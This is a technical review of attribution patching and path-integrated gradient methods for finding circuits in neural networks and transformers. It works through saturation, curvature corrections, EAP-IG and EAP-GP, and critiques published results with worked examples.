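AtP* can still miss components, so the same paper offers a check that uses gradients only for the initial ranking. After setting aside the components with the highest estimates, the researcher patches random subsets of the rest and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. With enough samples, this gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect still missing. Saturation can't distort the result, because each patch fully replaces the activations. However, the bound relies on the components' effects roughly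 adding up, which they don't when components are redundant.

### Estimates that are too large

Curvature can make an attribution score too large as well as too small. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced edge attribution patching and compared its scores with activation patching on a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. The agreement was weak (R² = 0.27). For the edge with the most extreme score, they moved the value gradually from clean to corrupted and found that the metric rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the slope at the clean end overestimated the effect. The other outlying edges they plotted behaved the same way.

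Syed and colleagues also report that the line of best fit has a slope of 0.531, and take this to mean that attribution patching roughly doubles the true effects. That inference is doubtful, because when two measurements agree as loosely as these do, a fitted line is shallow even if neither is larger overall. If they used ordinary least squares, their figures imply that the two sets of scores have nearly the same spread, and that swapping the axes and refitting would give a slope of about 0.51. By the same reasoning, that slope would mean that *activation* patching doubles the effects. The curves for individual edges are much better evidence of overestimation, but they cover only a few outliers.

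Those outliers may not be typical either. The further examples all start from the token and position embeddings, and Syed and colleagues suspect that a mixture of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model, since it doesn't correspond to any real token. They did not expect the same curve for connections between later components. So the levelling-off shows response saturation along the path, but it isn't clear that any single softmax saturated.

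Despite the weak agreement, edge attribution patching was good at finding circuits. Syed and colleagues tested it on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. On two of them, it recovered the known connections better than ACDC, an automated method that uses activation patching. The results improved further when they then ran ACDC on the remaining connections. This second step removes connections with inflated scores, but it can't restore any that the first step discarded.

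The choice of metric can make attribution patching miss every component that matters. ACDC's developers had recommended the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the clean model's. The divergence is zero for the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero and every component gets a score of zero. As with the dip in the GELU, the divergence may still rise quickly on either side of the minimum. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using measures such as the logit difference.

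### What researchers use now

These two papers are from 2023 and 2024, and later work has used the estimate more than the corrections. Zhang and Wang describe attribution patching as a standard tool for circuit discovery and for tracing circuits at large scale, and list AtP* among the partial remedies that preceded their own second-order correction. Interaction-aware backpropagation, from 2025, also builds on edge attribution patching. On a public circuit-finding benchmark, it is compared with plain edge attribution patching and a version that averages gradients along a path, but not with AtP*.

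*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) includes AtP* as a baseline. They ranked the neurons of Gemma-2-9B by an estimate, ran actual patching on the top ones, and measured the remaining error over all neurons in a layer. On indirect object identification, ranking by AtP* instead of plain attribution patching reduced the error from 1.292% to 1.286% and increased the time per layer from 2.61 to 3.46 seconds. The gains on the two other tasks were also tiny. But neurons have no queries or keys, so AtP*'s query-key fix didn't apply, and the comparison in effect tested only GradDrop. The experiments on attention heads used plain attribution patching, not AtP*.

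The query-key fix is well known, but none of these papers uses it by default. One likely reason is that most researchers score whole heads, neurons or connections, and the simple form of the fix applies only to individual queries and keys. There is a version for connections, but on a 100-token prompt it can multiply the compute needed to combine the gradients for connections into queries and keys by about 50. Saturated attention also may not matter much for some kinds of patch. When *Whose Effect Is It?* replaced the model's whole internal state at one point and froze the attention weights, 0.90 of the effect remained, so most of it did not depend on changes in attention.

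A precaution that takes less compute is to take the gradient at both ends. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses plain attribution patching to find the attention heads that drive particular features in a model that reads images and text. It calculates every score twice, once with the gradient from the clean run and once with that from the corrupted run, and the top heads were largely the same. In the two-position example, this check would have exposed the missing key, because the estimates from the two ends are 0.02 and 0.84. The check fails when the attention is saturated at both ends. If the gap goes from 6 to −6, the weight changes by 0.995, but both estimates are 0.03.

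## Does looking beyond the local gradient solve the problem?

If the gradients at both ends of a change are near zero, the only option is to look between them. For the attention weight that falls by 0.995 as its score gap goes from 6 to −6, the average slope is 0.995/12, or 0.083, and a linear estimate with that slope is exactly right. DeepLIFT finds the average slope by dividing the change in a unit's output by the change in its input. Integrated gradients finds it by averaging the slope at several points between the two ends. Just five evenly spaced points give an estimated fall of 0.98.

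### Comparing each unit with a reference

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT. It runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input, and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. For a neuron y with a single input x, its "Rescale" rule uses the multiplier

m = Δy / Δx

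where ordinary backpropagation would use the derivative dy/dx. Multipliers combine through the layers in the same way as derivatives, so a single backward pass gives a score for every input.

In the earlier example, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), suppose x rises from a reference of 0 to an input of 2. The ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is 0.5. The two minus signs in F cancel, so the multiplier from x to F is also 0.5. The score for x is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in F.

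Shrikumar and colleagues use the two-input version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), as their example. At (1, 1), DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 0.5, so it handles a case of redundancy that removing one input at a time does not reveal.

The Rescale rule fails on other kinds of interaction. For min(x₁, x₂) with a reference of (0, 0), it gives all the credit to the smaller input. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately and divides the credit equally in this example.

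Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Their example is this pair:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), both output 1, up from 0 at the reference (0, 0). The Rescale rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in f, but 2 and −1 in g. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both, because gradients depend only on the function, not on how a network computes it.

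### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients follows from the chain rule. Draw a straight line from the reference x′ to the input x, and let α run from 0 to 1 along it. At each point on the line, the output changes at the rate

dF/dα = sum over i of (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∂F/∂x(i)

Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. The left side becomes F(x) − F(x′), and the right side becomes a sum with one term for each input:

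IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × (average of ∂F/∂x(i) along the line)

These terms are the integrated gradients scores. They satisfy completeness because the derivation only divides up the total change in the output.

For F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2, and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. (Walker and colleagues give 2 for this example, which can't be right because F rises by only 1.)

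In practice, we approximate the average by sampling a finite number of points. If we sample the slope of F at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, it is 1 at two of the five points, so the score is 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points to come within 5% of the exact integral, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. By completeness, the exact scores add up to the change in the output, so if the approximate scores don't add up to roughly that amount, there are too few points.

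The extra computation doesn't always improve the results. On a network that classified handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used each method's scores to choose which pixels to erase in order to turn one digit into another. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input. They concluded that saturation was not a common problem for that network.

The same idea works for hidden units. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a neuron y as

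conductance(y) = integral from α = 0 to 1 of (∂F/∂y × dy/dα)

Conductance weights the gradient at each point on the path by how fast the neuron is changing there. In the network F, the hidden unit ReLU(1 − x) falls from 1 to 0, and the slope of F with respect to it is always −1, so its conductance is 1. The conductances of all the neurons in any layer add up to the change in the output.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on the image classifier Inception, using 100 photographs. They removed filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the image) in order of conductance. The prediction changed after they had removed an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters.

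However, plain gradients agreed more closely with the effect of removing a single filter than conductance did. For each measure, Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten filters it ranked highest in each photograph and compared their scores with the effects of removing them one at a time. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.79 for conductance. They discount this result because removing one filter at a time closely resembles what a gradient estimates. But activation patching also changes one component at a time, so the result is relevant to researchers who want to predict patching effects. It also suggests that a network's output can be flat with respect to the brightness of its input but still sensitive to individual filters.

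### When most of the path is flat

A path from an uninformative reference to a saturated input has to cross the saturated region. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much that part of the path contributes to the scores in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020). They split the path where the logit has completed 90% of its rise. In the classifier Inception-v3, this happened 28% of the way along the path (α = 0.28) on average over 2,500 photographs, so almost three quarters of the path covered the last tenth of the rise.

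By completeness, the scores from the saturated part add up to only a tenth of the change in the logit. But when Miglani and colleagues compared the overall size of the scores, ignoring sign, those from the saturated part were about 2.5 times as large as those from the unsaturated part. The ratio was 1.8 for the classifier ResNet-50 and 1.7 for VGG-19.

This is possible because completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. Suppose that, over the flat part of the path, one pixel has a slope of +3 and its neighbour a slope of −3, and both brighten by 0.7. They receive scores of +2.1 and −2.1, although the output hasn't changed. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) shows this happening in a real classifier. For one photograph, the gradient stayed large after α = 0.3, but the output hardly changed because the gradient pointed in directions in which the path wasn't moving.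 Gradients at neighbouring points on the path also tend to be similar, so the noise accumulates instead of averaging out.

The flat half of F has a slope of exactly zero, so it adds nothing to the score, including noise. Noise accumulates where the output is flat along the path but steep in other directions.

This seems to conflict with the 2016 study of Inception, in which the gradients for a photograph of a camera nearly vanished at high brightness. The difference may arise because the 2016 study used the probability after the softmax, while Miglani and colleagues used the logit. At the camera's score of 0.9938, the slope of the probability with respect to its logit is only 0.006. The softmax can therefore make the gradient at the end of the path tiny even for important inputs, but it can also reduce the noise that this region adds to an average over the whole path.

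Using only the unsaturated part of the path improved the scores somewhat. The table gives the averages for Inception-v3. To measure faithfulness, Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in descending order of score, then in ascending order, and measured the gap between the two logit curves.

| Measure | Unsaturated part | Saturated part | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
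| Sensitivity to small input noise (lower is better) | 0.534 | 0.671 | 0.571 |

The saturated part still contained some information, since a ranking whose top and bottom pixels mattered equally would have a faithfulness of 0.

### Changing the path or the weights

Guided Integrated Gradients, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, chooses the path as it goes instead of cutting it short. At each step, it moves only the 10% of pixels with the smallest gradients towards their final values. It multiplies each gradient by the distance the pixel moves, so completeness still holds.

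Kapishnikov and colleagues tested how well the scores picked out the regions people had marked as containing the object. For Inception on ordinary photographs, the new path raised the result from 0.655 to 0.712. A simple edge detector that did not use the network reached 0.610, so the test may depend more on where objects are than on how the network recognises them. On photographs of retinas, the new path lowered the result from 0.833 to 0.619, but forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised it to 0.863. A path that strays far from the straight line can pass through images unlike anything in the training data, which may explain the drop to 0.619.

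Walker and colleagues' Integrated Decision Gradients keeps the straight-line path but multiplies each gradient by dF/dα, the rate at which the output changes along the path. Gradients from a completely flat region therefore contribute nothing. The method also takes more samples where the output changes quickly. In one example, 50 samples placed this way gave scores as good as 600 evenly spaced ones. On tests that add or remove pixels in order of importance, the method did better than ordinary integrated gradients, the truncated path and Guided Integrated Gradients.

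The paper says that the method satisfies the same axioms as integrated gradients, including completeness, provided that the output never decreases along the path. This is incorrect. Adding the scores over all the inputs gives

integral from α = 0 to 1 of (dF/dα)²

For F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), dF/dα is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the total is 2² × 0.5 = 2, although F rises by only 1. Doubling F would quadruple every score. The scores may still give a useful ranking, but they aren't shares of the output.

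*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) changes both the path and the reference. The method starts at the input and takes steps that make the network's internal representation more like its representation of an example from another class. The point where the steps end becomes the reference. Because the method multiplies each gradient by the actual step, completeness holds relative to that end point.

On ImageNet photographs, IG² scored 0.805 for agreement with the marked objects, compared with 0.536 for a straight line from a black image. Straight lines from images in the dataset scored 0.666, so nearly half of the gain may come from replacing the black image. IG² had almost no advantage on text. In a test that gradually added a question's words in order of importance, it scored 0.942 and ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.937.

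### The path and the reference decide the answer

Zhuo and Ge use the function max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the point (3, 3) to argue for a better path. The output there is 3. On the straight line from (0, 0), x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so x₂ has a gradient of zero throughout and gets no credit. Other choices give different scores:

| Reference | Path to (3, 3) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
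| (0, 0) | Straight line | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | Straight line | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Both together to (2, 3), then x₁ alone | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 3) | Straight line | 1 | 0 |

The fourth row roughly follows IG²'s path in reverse. While both inputs rise together, x₁ and x₂ − 1 are equal, and the table divides the credit evenly. Every row satisfies completeness, since the output is 0 at the first two references and 2 at (0, 3), so completeness can't determine which row is right.

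Zhuo and Ge consider a score of zero for x₂ unintuitive, but it is defensible because setting x₂ to 0 while x₁ stays at 3 leaves the output at 3. Setting x₁ to 0 while x₂ stays at 3 lowers the output to 2, so patching one input at a time would give x₁ an effect of 1 and x₂ an effect of 0, which don't add up to 3. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar choice for min(x₁, x₂), between giving one input all the credit and dividing it equally, and call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

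Circuit discovery leaves less choice, because the corrupted prompt supplies the reference and activation patching defines the effect that the scores are meant to estimate. Patching measures the effect of changing one component while everything else starts from its clean value. Completeness instead requires the scores to sum to the total difference in output between the clean and corrupted prompts, so a method that achieves it may still predict patching effects badly.

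### Averaging gradients in a transformer

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined integrated gradients with edge attribution patching, and called the result EAP-IG. It blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. The score of a connection is

(corrupted value − clean value) × (average gradient over the blends)

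Hanna and colleagues used five blends, so the method takes roughly five times as much computation as edge attribution patching. Blending also makes the KL divergence usable as a metric, since its gradient is not zero on a blend of the two prompts.

This formula is complete for the embeddings, which change at a constant rate along the path. The value carried by a connection deeper in the model may change mostly within a short part of the path, which the formula ignores. Suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1, a hidden value is h = x², and the metric is M = h². The metric rises by 1. The average of ∂M/∂h = 2x² along the path is 2/3, and h changes by 1, so the EAP-IG formula gives 0.67. Conductance accounts for the changing speed of h and gives 1. A variant of EAP-IG avoids this error by blending the internal activations directly. It is slower, because the computation it needs grows with the depth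 of the model, and Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well as EAP-IG.

They judged the methods by faithfulness, which is how much of the model's original performance remains when the connections in a circuit are kept and all the others are replaced with their values from the corrupted prompt. They looked for circuits with 1–2% of the connections and a score of at least 0.85, on a scale where the full model scores 1 and the model on corrupted prompts scores 0. Across six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as those from edge attribution patching. On some tasks, circuits built from actual patching effects were more faithful than both.

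This supports averaging, but doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from correcting for saturation. Averaging over several points also reduces error from ordinary curvature, including cases where the gradient at the clean prompt is too large.

Later papers often cite saturation as the reason for using EAP-IG. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which looks for circuits behind inflated statements of confidence, mentions it only in general terms. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), on editing a model's knowledge, attributes the problem to neurons that are "fully activated" and so have a local gradient near zero. Sigmoid units behave this way, but ReLU and GELU neurons don't, so this is probably not what goes wrong in most language models.

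### Bending the path in a transformer

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that EAP-IG also has a saturation problem. For one connection in a GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path and appreciably larger only in the middle. Their method, EAP-GP, starts at the clean activation and bends the path by repeatedly stepping in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output with the corrupted activation.

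This diagnosis differs from that of Miglani and colleagues. If gradients are close to zero, they add almost nothing to the average, so they can't create much noise. The problem would be that too few of the five samples fall where the gradient is large. Of the samples at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only two are strictly inside the middle region. Taking more samples, or placing them as Walker and colleagues do, would be a simpler solution.

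Zhang and colleagues tested EAP-GP on GPT-2 Small, Medium and XL, using the same six tasks as Hanna and colleagues. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits in GPT-2 Small with 97.5% of the connections removed, as a percentage of the full model's performance.

| Task | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 56.9 | 62.5 | 80.1 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 75.9 | 84.6 | 96.1 |
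| Gender bias | 90.1 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Capital and country | 60.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 |
| Hypernymy (naming a word's category) | 45.6 | 55.6 | 67.2 |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

The gains are large on three tasks and small or absent on the others. Over all the circuit sizes in GPT-2 Small, EAP-GP was less faithful than EAP-IG in 8 of 42 comparisons, by at most 1.5 percentage points. Four of the eight were on the greater-than task. For that task, the paper's main text reports 97.6 for EAP-IG and 99.8 for EAP-GP, which reverses their order in the table at the same circuit size. In the two larger models, most of the comparisons EAP-GP lost were on subject–verb agreement, where both methods scored above 98%. On hypernymy in GPT-2 XL, EAP-GP led by 14 points for the smallest circuits.

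EAP-GP took 232.5 seconds on indirect object identification, compared with 49.7 for EAP-IG. In the same time, EAP-IG could use about 23 samples instead of 5, but Zhang and colleagues don't test this. The extra samples might not be enough for EAP-IG to match EAP-GP, since Hanna and colleagues had settled on five as sufficient. But without that test, we can't tell how much of EAP-GP's gain comes from its bent path and how much would come from sampling a straight path more finely.

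### Does the bent path keep completeness?

A path method keeps completeness on a curved path only if it multiplies each gradient by the distance moved at that step. Guided Integrated Gradients and IG² both do this. EAP-GP instead averages the gradients along the bent path and multiplies the average by the straight-line difference between the clean and corrupted values:

(clean value − corrupted value) × (average gradient along the bent path)

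EAP-GP's formula doesn't preserve completeness. Suppose that one activation x moves from 2 to 0 and the metric is F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The path takes one step to cross the flat region from 2 to 1, and four steps of 0.25 to go from 1 to 0. Multiplying each gradient by its own step gives a change of 4 × 0.25 × 1 = 1, which is correct. EAP-GP's formula instead multiplies the total distance, 2, by the average gradient over the five steps, 0.8, which gives 1.6. The faster an activation leaves the flat region, the more the formula overestimates its effect.

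The path may also end somewhere other than the corrupted activation. In the published formula, every step has a length of 1 and follows the gradient of the output, so nothing ensures that the path reaches the corrupted activation. Yet the score uses the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. Zhuo and Ge avoid this problem by using the point where their path ends as the reference. The fixed step length might also explain why faithfulness sometimes fell when Zhang and colleagues used more than five steps, since extra steps would lengthen the path rather than sample it more finely.

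Losing completeness isn't a decisive objection to EAP-GP, because circuit discovery needs only a good ranking, and EAP-IG also lacks completeness for most connections. However, the formula overestimates scores by a factor that depends on how each activation moves along the path, which can change the ranking. The case for EAP-GP therefore depends on its measured faithfulness rather than on the theory behind integrated gradients.

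### How stable are the resulting circuits?

Zhang and colleagues report a single faithfulness figure for each circuit size, without estimating how much it would vary on another sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this kind of variation for edge attribution patching and EAP-IG, including the versions that blend inputs and activations. They also tested a method that averages only the gradients from the clean and corrupted ends. They used three tasks and tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

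To measure the effect of sampling, they made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and repeated the whole circuit search on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 300 connections with 200 in common have an index of 200/400, or 0.5. They also varied the wording of the prompts, the type of corruption and the way of combining scores across prompts.

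Small changes like these produced very different circuits. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, no method consistently produced the least variable circuits. So averaging gradients along a path can make a circuit more faithful without making it more reproducible.

For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues also computed the exact patching effect of every connection on every prompt, without using gradients. These exact effects already varied a great deal from prompt to prompt, so saturation is probably not the main cause of the variation. The gradient approximations added further noise, and a better integration path could reduce only that added noise. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit changes. This would also help establish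 whether a difference of one or two points between EAP-IG and EAP-GP is meaningful.

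## How much of attribution patching's error comes from saturation?

Attribution patching can miss a component because attention is saturated, but ordinary curvature and nearly cancelling effects can also make its estimates wrong. Nobody has directly measured saturation's share of the total error. The best evidence comes from studies that correct the estimates in different ways and measure how much error each correction removes. These studies suggest that saturation explains little of the error for a typical attention head or neuron, though it may explain some of the worst misses.

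Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the downstream network responds to a patch, not from any nonlinearity at the patched component itself. Saturation could still contribute to this error, since the downstream network also contains operations that can saturate.

### Adding curvature to the estimate

Attribution patching follows a straight line from the component's starting value a. A better approximation also accounts for how fast the slope changes. The second derivatives of the metric with respect to the entries of a form a matrix called the Hessian, H, and the error splits into two parts:

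M(a + δ) − M(a) − δ · ∇M(a) = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The term ½ δᵀHδ comes from the curvature at the starting point. The remainder comes from changes in the curvature between there and the patched activation. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most L, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6. It is therefore minor for small patches, but for large ones it can exceed the curvature term.

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the curvature term to the usual estimate. It needs only the product Hδ, which takes one more backward pass, and not the full Hessian H, which would be far too large to compute. On Pythia-410M, the corrected estimates took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

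The same product gives a warning sign, the reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |δ · ∇M(a)|

A large score means the curvature term is large compared with the original estimate, so the estimate is suspect. Zhang and Wang recommend correcting the estimate when the score exceeds a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3.

For large patches, they also offer a multi-step version. It divides the patch into K equal steps, recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the results. The bound on the remainder is proportional to 1/K².

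### The correction on saturated attention

In the two-position example, the gap between the attention scores falls from 6 to −2, and the first position's weight falls by 0.88. The linear estimate of this change is −0.02. The second derivative of the weight is s(1 − s)(1 − 2s), or −0.00245 at the starting point, so the curvature term is ½ × 64 × −0.00245 = −0.08. Adding it gives a corrected estimate of −0.10, which is far too small in magnitude. The reliability score of about 4 flags the error. Using five steps gives an estimate of −0.92.

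The table applies the same calculation to the other patches from that example:

| Score gap before | Score gap after | True change | Linear estimate | One-step correction | Five steps | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.92 | 4.0 |
| −2 | 6 | +0.88 | +0.84 | +3.40 | +0.91 | 3.0 |
| 6 | −6 | −0.995 | −0.03 | −0.21 | −0.99 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 12 | +0.002 | +0.015 | −0.03 | +0.002 | 3.0 |
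| 0 | 6 | +0.50 | +1.50 | +1.50 | +0.51 | 0 |

Five steps work well in every row, but in the second row a single step turns a nearly correct estimate into one almost four times too large. The reliability score is also wrong in both directions. It flags the nearly correct estimate in the second row, yet it is 0 in the last row, where the estimate is three times too large. That score is 0 because the sigmoid has zero curvature at a gap of 0, where it is steepest.

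For an attention weight that starts near 0 or 1, the score is about half the change in the gap, however flat the curve is. A patch that leaves the flat region can therefore get the same score as one that stays inside it.

An exactly flat function is harder to handle. For F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, both the slope and the curvature are zero, so the reliability score is 0/0. Zhang and Wang flag any component whose estimate is exactly zero, but the one-step correction then adds zero. If the component also has a small linear effect by another route, the score doesn't detect the problem. For example, when x falls from 2 to 0 in F(x) + 0.1x, the true change is −1.2 and the estimate is −0.2, but the reliability score is 0.

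Current models mostly use smooth activation functions, but a strongly switched-off GELU neuron is nearly as bad. If its input rises from −5 to 2, its output rises by 1.95, but the one-step correction predicts a fall of 0.0009. The reliability score is about 17, so a researcher would at least know to patch the neuron.

### What happened in real models

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure was the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They tested 14 combinations of model and task, and the tasks included indirect object identification (IOI), factual completion and greater-than. The table shows six of these combinations.

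| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow to run |

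The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations and more than doubled it in the other, Pythia-410M on IOI. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to patches too large for a single step, as in the second row of the attention table.

The integrated gradients column comes from a slow version that moves one head at a time and should give the exact patching effect with enough samples. When Zhang and Wang compared it with the five-step correction on nine tasks at equal compute, the two were statistically tied on seven, and the five-step correction did better on the other two. Zhang and Wang also report that five steps beat 35 samples of integrated gradients on Pythia-410M's IOI task, 18.0 to 18.5. But ten samples had already reached 17.3, so this isn't good evidence that their method is more efficient.

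The factual results are odd because both multi-step methods still had an error of about 64 on Pythia-410M, although their errors should approach zero as the steps get finer. The effect may change abruptly over a very short part of the path, or the methods may be estimating a slightly different intervention from the one they are scored against. Zhang and Wang don't explain the errors, so we can't attribute them to saturation or curvature.

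The errors were much smaller for typical heads. In the four models with published medians, the median error was between 4% and 7%, and the one-step correction removed 72–90% of it. The same correction removes only 9% of the error in the saturated attention example, so it would have removed far less here if most errors came from patches that leave a flat region. The typical error on a head's output therefore appears to come from ordinary, mild curvature.

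For the five most important heads on GPT-2's IOI task, however, one step removed a third of the error and five steps removed most of the rest. Saturation would produce this pattern, but so would any curve that bends more at some points along the path than at others.

Such an error can change which heads seem important to a circuit. In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) had the 7th largest true effect on IOI of the model's 144 heads, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, estimating its effect as 0.174 instead of 0.765. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the head's rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 was well above the threshold, so a researcher would have known to check it.

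L4H11 is a clear false negative, but its cause is uncertain. A head in layer 4 acts largely through later layers, so saturated attention in one of those layers could have hidden its effect. To check this, we would need to know whether the later attention weights started near 0 or 1 and moved when L4H11 was patched, which Zhang and Wang don't report.

The reliability score was useful but imprecise. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and about two thirds of those were false alarms.

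### Is the error local or downstream?

Zhang and Wang base their claim about the source of the error on a comparison between f″(z), the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function f at input z, and the curvature of the metric with respect to z. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z) across three models, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using ½f″(z)δ² as a correction gave errors of more than 750%.

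This comparison doesn't isolate the local contribution. Let G be the metric as a function of the neuron's output. By the chain rule, the curvature of the metric with respect to z is

G″(f(z)) × f′(z)² + G′(f(z)) × f″(z)

The local contribution is the last term, f″(z) multiplied by G′, the effect of the neuron's output on the metric. The correction Zhang and Wang tried leaves out G′. Some neurons raise the metric and others lower it, by very different amounts, so f″(z) alone could correlate poorly with the total even if all the curvature were local.

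Kramár and colleagues' measurements include a better test. They compare attribution patching's estimates of a neuron's effect when it uses the neuron's value before the activation function and when it uses the value after. They note that this choice doesn't affect activation patching, because replacing the function's input also replaces its output. Only the estimate changes, so any extra error from using the value before the function comes from the function itself.

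| Model | Median error before activation function | Median error after it | Share of the error removed by correction, before | Share removed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 4.3% | 66.7% | 7.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 6.2% | 55.8% | 2.2% |

Most of the error for neurons measured before the activation function therefore comes from that function. Measuring them after it removes more of the error than the Hessian correction does, and needs no extra computation. For attention heads, Zhang and Wang's claim holds almost by definition, because they measured each head at its output, after the softmax, so any remaining nonlinearity had to be downstream.

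A local error needn't come from saturation either. At the bottom of the GELU's dip, where the slope is zero, raising the input by 1 raises the output by 0.32, and the one-step correction predicts a rise of 0.22. A correction that removes about 60% of the typical error is much more consistent with this kind of curvature than with neurons that are firmly switched off.

AtP* doesn't use curvature, although Zhang and Wang say that it and other earlier fixes fail because they use only local curvature. It recomputes the softmax exactly, so in the attention example it gives the correct −0.88, where the one-step correction gives −0.10. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* describes the other fix they call local, which changes the gradient at softmax and normalisation steps throughout the network.

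Zhang and Wang omit AtP* from their main comparison but test their own version of it in an appendix. It reduced the median error on Pythia-410M's heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the Hessian correction reduced it to 1.0%. They measured only head outputs, so they didn't test AtP*'s main strength, its softmax fix for queries and keys. They also say AtP* linearises the softmax, which differs from the original method. A fair test would compare both methods on queries and keys.

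### Changing the backward pass

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, improve the estimates without computing any curvature. Relevance patching, or RelP, has the same formula as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, this changes two things:

- In layer normalisation, RelP treats the denominator as a constant.
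- For a GELU neuron, it uses the ratio of output to input, Φ(x), instead of the slope, Φ(x) + xφ(x).

Neither change helps much with a saturated unit. At x = −5, Φ(x) is about 0.0000003, so a switched-off neuron still gets a coefficient near zero. Jafari and colleagues also used no special rule for attention, so the gradient through a saturated softmax was as small as before.

Even so, the estimates agreed much better with activation patching. The table gives the correlations on 100 IOI prompts, with attribution patching before each arrow and RelP after it.

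| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

This is some of the best evidence that saturation is not the main problem for large components. In the GPT-2 models, most of the disagreement disappeared even though saturated units still had gradients near zero. However, a few very large effects can dominate a correlation, so a high correlation doesn't rule out individual false negatives. A lot of error in the larger Qwen model also remains unexplained.

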